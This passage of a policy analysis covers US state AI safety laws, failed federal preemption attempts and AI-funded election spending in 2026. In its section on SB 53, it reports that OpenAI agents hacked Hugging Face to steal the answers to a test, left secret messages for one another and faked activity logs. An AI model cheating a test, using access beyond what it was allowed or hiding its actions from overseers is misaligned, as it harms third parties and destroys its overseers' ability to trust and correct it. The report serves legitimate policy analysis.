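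A bill also creates a record of who took which side, which makes it much easier to hold people to account for opposing a bill than for not signing an open letter. Two years after eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047, Mission Local asked them whether they regretted it. Most declined to comment or didn't reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna stood by their opposition, and Khanna argued that the federal government should regulate AI instead.

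Campaigners can also change a bill to win support, as Wiener did in August 2024. Letter organisers can't easily do this, because people have already signed the original wording. Negotiating over specific clauses also shows what each opponent objects to, because a company that says it supports safety has to decide whether to accept a specific requirement, such as a 72-hour reporting deadline.

A bill's outcome affects its author's reputation. Wiener kept working on AI safety after a public defeat, whereas a politician who had only signed a statement could have moved on. He and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026 with their AI bills as part of their record.

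Bills are not more effective than open letters at every stage. Few people in California's legislature would have spent time on extinction risk in 2024 if scientists and company heads had not already said publicly that they took it seriously. Deadlines can also favour a bill's opponents, as may have happened in September 2025, when supporters of SB 53 had a week to accept the cuts or risk losing the bill for the year.

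### The price of a signature

Campaigners often give up parts of a bill to get it passed, without knowing in advance how much they will have to concede. Wiener's concessions in August 2024 won over Anthropic but not Newsom. In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet were still listed as opponents four days after the final cuts, though the list may have been out of date. The cuts probably helped secure Newsom's signature, but he might also have signed a version that kept the audits, in which case the sponsors conceded more than they had to.

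The governors' influence on these bills resembles the president's in the lobbying study by Baumgartner and colleagues. After a campaign gets its bill through the legislature, it may still have to negotiate with the governor, who can veto it.

Some critics think the laws are now too weak to do much. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments to SB 53 left too few people protected. The new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and engineers on other teams who notice something alarming. Older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, but a company can do something very dangerous with AI without breaking the law.

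The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, thought even the weaker rules in SB 53 went too far. It argued that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was vague and based on hypothetical scenarios, and that detailed public reports would reveal commercial secrets, help attackers find weaknesses and drive developers out of California. The association was right that publication has drawbacks, and the law lets companies remove sensitive details for that reason. Its claim that the rules would burden start-ups is weaker, because a frontier developer below the $500 million threshold has to publish little more than a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, although it must also report serious incidents.

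The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank that usually prefers light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Supporters of stricter laws could accept that argument and still ask whether SB 53 makes companies disclose the right things.

### SB 53 and the OpenAI hack

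SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, the public learned that OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to an internal test of their hacking skills. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

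- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The first three did not apply, because the hack did not kill or physically injure anyone and the damage was not catastrophic. The fourth came closer, because outside investigators found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. But the law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reported that this exemption covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading could be challenged, because OpenAI designed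 the test to measure hacking, not deception. If a court accepted that argument, OpenAI might have had a duty to report the incident.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have fitted the incident much better. It required a report when a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm, even if nobody had been hurt. If Hochul had signed that version without a deal to replace it, it would have taken effect around March 2026. Wiener believes SB 1047 would also have covered the hack.

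This is the clearest example so far of what the campaigns lost by compromising. One of the September cuts to SB 53 limited reporting of some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, but it is uncertain whether the earlier draft would have covered this attack. A reporting rule would not necessarily have prevented the attack, but officials could have learned of it sooner. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity as early as May.

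California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI itself has called on California to strengthen SB 53. Newsom's office told critics that he had signed a law "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

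It is hard to tell how well the rest of the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Before the bill passed, the California Department of Justice estimated that enforcing the law would require eight staff and about $2 million a year, and warned that it could not do the work without extra funding.

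*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, calls SB 53 a critical first step but recommends that California get more information about serious incidents and build up independent testing. One of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic. The report's support for the law's general approach is therefore unsurprising, which gives more weight to its conclusion that the law needs strengthening.

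### The return of audits in Illinois

The amended RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet about how it works. On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker made Illinois the third state in this group when he signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Both earlier campaigns lost this provision. Illinois is the first state to enact it, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

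The earlier laws in California and New York likely influenced Illinois's stronger requirement. The Hugging Face hack can't explain it, because OpenAI disclosed the hack about two weeks after Pritzker signed the law. Illinois lawmakers built on the earlier laws, as Dougherty (2026) reported, and could add audits to a framework that the largest companies already had to follow. A provision that one campaign trades away may therefore return in another state, although the California and New York laws still don't require audits.

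Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that their similar rules effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states as elsewhere. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

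## Why have attempts to override state AI laws failed in Congress?

Congress could override the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by passing its own law, and many AI companies would like it to. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws. After both attempts failed, President Trump tried to achieve part of the same goal by executive order. The latest attempt, from a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, would replace the state safety rules with federal ones.

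| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May to July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium, later a condition on federal money | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Block on state laws | Dropped by Republican leaders |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | In effect, but no court ruling against a state |
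| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Three-year block on laws about developing AI models | Frontier-safety part became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Block in three areas of frontier safety | Not passed; a sponsor is rewriting it |

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption point first to the number of state AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. A company that sells across the country must work out which of these laws apply to it and follow them. Supporters also say this burden helps China. "A fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down," Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an industry-aligned group, told The Texas Tribune (2025).

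CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it deserves little weight.

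A better argument is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. If California sets the rules for it, people in Ohio live under rules made by legislators they did not elect. But this supports a federal law that sets rules for frontier models, which the 2025 moratorium did not do. It would have replaced the state laws it covered with "essentially nothing", according to LawAI, a legal research group that works on AI.

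### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal grants for AI and broadband. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, cleared this version, according to Inside Privacy.

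The new wording gave opponents another argument. Advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose access to an entire $42 billion broadband programme, not just $500 million in new money (Axios, 2025). They may have overstated the danger, since Insurance Journal (2025) described the restriction as covering only the $500 million. Still, the risk to popular internet grants became one of the main objections among Republican senators, alongside their wish to keep their own states' AI laws.

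Opponents of the override included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Parents whose children had died after harm online also appealed to Congress. The conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and says he texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* reports that Davis thought the White House AI adviser David Sacks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Senator Ted Cruz were pressing the president to support the override. The industry side also lobbied by email, phone and text, and met with Senate staff.

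Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's loudest Republican opponent in the Senate. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that Blackburn hoped the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act.

To use the exemption, states would have to show that the exempted law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios (2025). That night LawAI published an analysis arguing that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. Late that day she abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted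 the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on Tuesday 1 July, and Cruz, who had proposed the moratorium, voted in favour.

### Did outside pressure cause the reversal?

The evidence of influence is better here than for most of the campaigns described so far. The text of the deal stayed the same between Sunday and Monday, but Blackburn changed her position after outside groups pointed out a specific flaw in the text. She told MeriTalk that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". According to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she also named governors, state legislators and attorneys general among the people a compromise had to protect. Cruz, who had a motive to blame outsiders but no reason to flatter them, complained that "outside interests opposed that deal". PBS quoted him telling reporters that it could have "passed easily" if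 Blackburn had stood by it.

Working out how much each group contributed is much harder. Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI, the youth group Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules. But Bannon and Davis were trying to persuade the same senator, Blackburn, on the same day, and the governors had been trying for longer. Blackburn also had her own reasons to listen to Tennesseans, as she announced a run for governor of the state five weeks later.

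Senate procedure helped the opponents but did not decide the outcome. Because of the Byrd Rule, Cruz tied the ban to broadband money, and the long series of amendment votes at the end of a budget bill let Blackburn force a decision. But the parliamentarian had allowed the provision, so opponents still had to defeat it. The split in the Republican party mattered more, and it overlaps with lobbying as an explanation because Republican governors and activists did much of the lobbying. Democrats and AI safety groups alone would have had little influence over a Republican majority.

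Transformer doubts that the moratorium's defeat was a victory for AI safety in particular, and thinks a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Blackburn, at least, seems likely to have accepted one, since she had been willing to give up state laws on extreme risks as long as she could keep those on children and artists.

### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The moratorium still had a chance on Monday evening, although the final vote went heavily against it. After Blackburn withdrew, one reporter counted three Republicans likely to vote against the moratorium. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them, the amendment to remove it would have had 50 votes, one short of passing unless the vice president broke the tie in its favor. Davis insisted that the opponents had more than three Republicans, and he may have been right.

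Nobody can know how many senators really supported the moratorium, because Cruz gave up before the vote and endorsed the amendment to remove it. After that, a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have angered governors and parents without saving it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. If the deal had held, the same senators might well have kept a five-year moratorium by a narrow margin.

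Republican leaders also had little reason to risk a quarrel over AI, because the wider bill had barely enough votes. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

The moratorium had a real chance of becoming law, since the House had already passed it as part of a bill that Trump signed three days after opponents blocked the moratorium. If it had become law, California might have had to choose between federal money and SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

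### The defence bill and the executive order

Republicans tried again that autumn, this time by adding the override to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which therefore attracts proposals that can't pass alone. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported that they had dropped the idea by early December. Some Republicans wanted to let states keep laws that shield children or prevent fraud, and the White House was considering a weaker version of the override.

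The case for crediting advocates is weaker this time. ARI and like-minded groups were campaigning for AI regulation, but the block never got a separate vote, and no one publicly reversed position as Blackburn had. A defence bill normally needs Democratic votes in the Senate, so leaders had a reason to remove anything divisive even without pressure from advocates.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to the broadband programme's money that was not meant for building networks. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

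Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is broadly right, because the federal government can sue a state, but a judge has to agree that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) still described it as an open question whether the task force would get a ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

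Several states still enacted AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December 2025, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement the following July. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him in writing to veto it.

Colorado did weaken its 2024 AI Act. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but the legislature had already amended the law once, so it might have weakened the law without them.

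### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal rules in exchange for a three-year block on state laws about AI development. Roll Call (2026) reported that Trahan had already faced "significant pushback" over the block. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all found reasons to oppose the draft. LawAI said Congress should not pass it, but called a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers "an excellent first step".

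Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. It would block states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws protecting minors, general laws that happen to apply to AI, and rules for businesses that use AI. The word "new" is odd, because the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, none of which is new.

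The federal rules would be stricter than California's in several ways:

- Large developers would need an independent audit every year.
- The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures continuously.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 has a limit of $1 million per violation.
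- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time.

An AI safety group could reasonably accept this trade, and some endorsed the bill, but ARI was not satisfied. Its president, Brad Carson, acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some of the critics' concerns, but pointed out that the block on state laws would start immediately while the market of private assessors would "take years to set up" (ARI). Until then, companies could operate with little oversight. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

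Outside criticism probably improved the bill's text. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Democratic co-sponsor Scott Peters thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for their input. Politicians often offer such thanks, but in this case the preemption clause had become much narrower.

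The bill also partly tests Transformer's bet, because it would override state laws on extreme risks but not those on child safety. It has not passed, which is slight evidence against the bet. But the bill would also impose duties on companies, and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements, so a moratorium on frontier safety laws without those duties might have fared differently.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This removes most of what the industry wanted, because developers would have to meet the federal minimum and any stricter state law. ARI had objected to the original clause since July, but Trahan changed it 16 days after Democrats won the House, so the election seems more likely than ARI's objections to have caused the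 change.

Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. The original bill, H.R. 9925, expires with the current Congress in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Blocking and enacting

Suppose a bill has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then past the president, with an 80% chance at each of these five steps. If the chances are independent, it becomes law with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Its supporters will probably win any given step, but they fail about two times in three overall because opponents only need to win once. The numbers are invented, and in practice the steps aren't independent, since a bill that does well in one chamber tends to do well in the other, which improves its odds. But the example shows why the same groups can help to stop a federal law and then struggle to pass one.

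The moratorium faced fewer obstacles than most proposals because it needed no Democratic votes and was part of a bill the president badly wanted. Its defeat is therefore better evidence of its opponents' strength than the failure of an ordinary bill would be.

Opponents of preemption have to defeat every attempt. If each attempt had a 33% chance of passing, at least one of four would pass about 80% of the time. Once a federal law overrode the states, its opponents would need consent at all five points to repeal it. Cruz and Representative Brett Guthrie were both talking about another attempt within days of the 2025 vote.

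The executive order weakens the advantage of blocking bills in Congress, since a president can act without Congress, but does not eliminate that advantage. The order can cost a state money, including legal fees, and might pressure it into rewriting its law, as may have happened in Colorado. A state willing to bear those costs can keep its law unless a court rules against it, and the next president can revoke the order.

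From January, the groups that defended state laws will be asking Congress for a new statute. The House will be friendlier to them, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI bill must also survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Companies that oppose a bill will then need only one chamber or the president to reject it.

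## What did money and votes change in the 2026 US elections?

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, after an election in which AI companies, their investors and their critics all spent millions of dollars. Elections can change AI policy in three ways. They decide who holds office. They also influence politicians who will run again, who may fear an attack or hope for help in their next campaign. Sometimes they also let voters decide a policy directly through a ballot measure.

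A super PAC that helps to elect a candidate changes AI policy only if its spending alters the result and the winner acts differently on AI from how the loser would have. If both candidates have the same views on AI, spending millions to elect one of them changes very little, even if the money decides the race.

### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the main industry network, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes its mission as fighting policies that would slow innovation, delay AI's benefits or let China take the lead in AI, and fighting the people who support those policies. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) lists gifts of $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's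 president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network's super PACs include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

Ads funded by AI super PACs often had little to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas because he was a "MAGA warrior".

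Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) with ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It wants binding rules for frontier developers and also has an arm for each party. Its president, Brad Carson, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which fought the federal override of state laws. Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network.

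*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. This condition may have had less effect than it suggests, because if Anthropic pays for a group's staff and lobbying, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this happened, because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors.

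Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, focused on defeating candidates the industry supported. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Both groups want to make AI money a liability for any politician who benefits from it.

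Industry-side super PACs spent much less on congressional races than the headline fundraising totals suggested. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and non-profits, including gifts from Anthropic. Leading the Future and its affiliates said in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Industry-side super PACs had spent only $27.9 million on federal races by 6 November, and Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

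Some of the announced money may never have arrived or may have been returned. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from tech workers. The federal figures also exclude state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future funded a PAC supporting the Republican Byron Donalds.

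### The New York 12th District primary

The two largest networks fought over the Democratic nomination for Jerry Nadler's House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to stop Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Public First spent heavily to help him. In the primary on 23 June 2026, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote.

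News reports give three different totals for what AI groups spent on the race.

| Total | For Bores | Against Bores | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Not given separately | Not given separately | Leading the Future and Public First |
| About $23 million | About $15 million | $8.1 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| $27 million | $19 million | $8 million | Leading the Future and all pro-safety super PACs |

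Sledge gives the lowest total. The middle total adds two figures from Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the highest comes from Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Stan and Rogelberg agree on the spending against Bores and differ mainly on the spending for him. Rogelberg's total is higher because it includes Public First's allies. Chenoweth (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, attributes nearly $19 million of support to three AI-focused groups. The two lower totals still differ by nearly $2 million, which may be because they use filings from different dates or count different committees as part of each network.

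On any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, but he lost to Lasher. Leading the Future has little reason to call the result a victory, because observers already expected Lasher to win and he was helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

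Even if the $8 million decided the race, it replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another. Bores knows AI unusually well and might have spent more of his time in Congress on it, but the two would probably have voted much the same way on AI. Public First's likely gain was also small compared with what it spent. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, the technology trade group that had opposed SB 53, told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

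Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Calvin said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The timing fits, and Bores became nationally known as the network's top target. But millions of dollars of support for Bores arrived during the same months, and the polls can't separate its effect from that of the backlash. Calvin also works for a group that campaigns for laws like Bores's.

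### When campaign money persuades voters

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combines 40 earlier field experiments on campaign persuasion with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign contacted randomly selected voters at the door, by phone or by mail, and researchers compared their choice of candidate with that of voters it had not contacted.

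Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact many months before the election sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had faded by the time they voted. They found exceptions when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked hard to find the voters who would care. Campaigns could also persuade people in primaries and ballot measures. A likely reason is that most voters in a general election choose their party's candidate, which they can't do in a primary because all the candidates belong to the same party.

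These findings apply imperfectly to super PACs, which mainly buy advertising, because most of the experiments tested personal contact or mail. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw (2022) compared places with more and less television advertising and found that advertising won votes, with larger effects in races for lower offices than for president. An industry trying to influence the House would therefore do best to advertise in close primaries, where voters know little about the candidates.

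The AI networks spent mostly on primaries. Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In one Texas primary, American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising on behalf of the winner, Chris Gober, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). In North Carolina, Public First spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who was ahead by little more than 1,000 votes after the primary (Axios, *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season*, 2026). With so small a margin, the money could easily have made the difference.

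Heavy spending didn't guarantee wins in primaries. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency groups put millions of dollars into the Illinois Democratic primaries in March and often lost.

### What happened in November

Two trackers give different totals for the whole campaign. Gage uses one run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy, which had recorded $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs as of 6 November. Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million of this and the industry side spent $27.9 million. Stan reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The trackers probably count different super PACs as AI groups. Both totals came out before committees' post-election reports were due on 3 December, so the final figures may be somewhat higher.

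By the Transformer count, the side that wanted regulation outspent the other by about 1.6 to one, the opposite of the usual pattern in AI lobbying. Both sides spent little by the standards of national politics. *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks* (Greenwood, 2026) puts the spending of President Trump's super PAC at about $471 million, roughly six times the total for all the AI groups.

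Gage lists the main November results for each network.

| Network | Results it wanted | Results it did not want |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida) won; favourites in safe seats won | Darline Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana) and Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina) lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (D, California) and Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska Senate) won | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (both R, Texas), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama) and Scott Singer (R, Florida) lost |
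| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost | None |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost | None |

Candidates' party predicted these results much better than the network backing them. Of the 13 candidates in the first two rows, all five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

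### How safe races inflate a win rate

Super PACs often announce what share of their candidates won. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which the AI networks used as a model, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

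Those two groups of races add up to 84 wins in 92, which is close to the network's own figure. But 74 of the 92 candidates were favourites, and almost all of them would have won anyway. In the competitive races, where money could have affected the result, Fairshake won 56% of the time. That figure includes primaries. In competitive general election races alone, Fairshake lost three out of four, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

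Backing a safe winner can still be worthwhile if it earns the winner's goodwill, but it doesn't show that the network can decide elections. Leading the Future's general election spending doesn't show that kind of influence either, since most of its roughly $10 million went to safe seats.

### The claims of credit and the Democratic wave

After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." The two smaller groups made 11 attacks on ten candidates, since both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and all ten lost. That record is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

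The wave gave other groups extreme records too. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) uses federal filings up to 13 November to measure the share of each group's general election spending that backed the winner. The share was 100% for WinSenate, a super PAC that supports Democrats, and 3% for SLF PAC, which supports Republicans. SLF PAC spent about $345 million in the races that had been called, $64 million more than WinSenate. Differences in the strategists' skill alone are very unlikely to explain this gap. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could have had an equally good record without changing any result.

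Guardrails Alliance's tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles whom Leading the Future had backed. He lost to a democratic socialist, Angela Gonzales-Torres, so a national swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain the result. This is the group's best case for having influenced a race, though it had only $1.2 million to divide among three candidates when it announced its first general election ads. Gomez may also have lost because voters wanted someone further to the left on issues other than AI.

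South Carolina is the best-known example on the other side. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Senator Darline Graham, according to Stan. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline" and won. The industry's money may have made that attack more convincing, but Andrews also attacked Graham over the cost of living and her loyalty to Trump, and Democrats won Senate races in Kansas and Texas the same night.

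Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had been "boosters" on its scorecard of views on AI. To judge whether supporting the industry contributed to their defeats, we would need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. On data centres, scores mostly followed party lines. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and Democrats averaged 1.97.

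A fairer test would compare each network's candidates with candidates of the same party, in similar districts, whom no AI group had supported or opposed. If Public First's Democrats ran several points ahead of comparable Democrats, its claim would be much more credible.

### Rewards and threats for sitting politicians

A super PAC can influence politicians it spends nothing on. Kovacevich described the networks' strategies as "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they wrote AI laws without the industry, while Public First wanted them to expect help for doing so. On this view, the $8 million spent against Bores was mainly a warning to other state legislators who might write their own RAISE Act.

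This kind of influence is difficult to measure. If a frightened legislator never introduces a bill, there is no vote to study. But an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016) tested one part of the process, whether money gets donors a hearing. Kalla and Broockman worked with an advocacy group that was asking 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. Everyone who would attend was a local campaign donor. The group's emails to randomly chosen offices described the attendees as donors, while its emails to the rest described them only as constituents.

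Offices that knew they were meeting donors made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for offices that didn't know. Those percentages represent only about eight offices and three offices, but senior staff in general were also three to four times as likely to attend when the office knew. The study measured access, not votes, and the attendees were ordinary donors who had given directly to campaigns. A super PAC that can spend $10 million in a single race presumably gets at least as much access.

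Fairshake's earlier success is the main reason to think threats can change policy. In 2024 it spent heavily to defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of the cryptocurrency industry, and took credit when he lost. Congress passed the GENIUS Act, its first major cryptocurrency law, in July 2025 with votes from many Democrats, some of whom may have had his defeat in mind. But Trump also wanted the law, and the industry had lobbied for it for years, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Fairshake's threat changed votes. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

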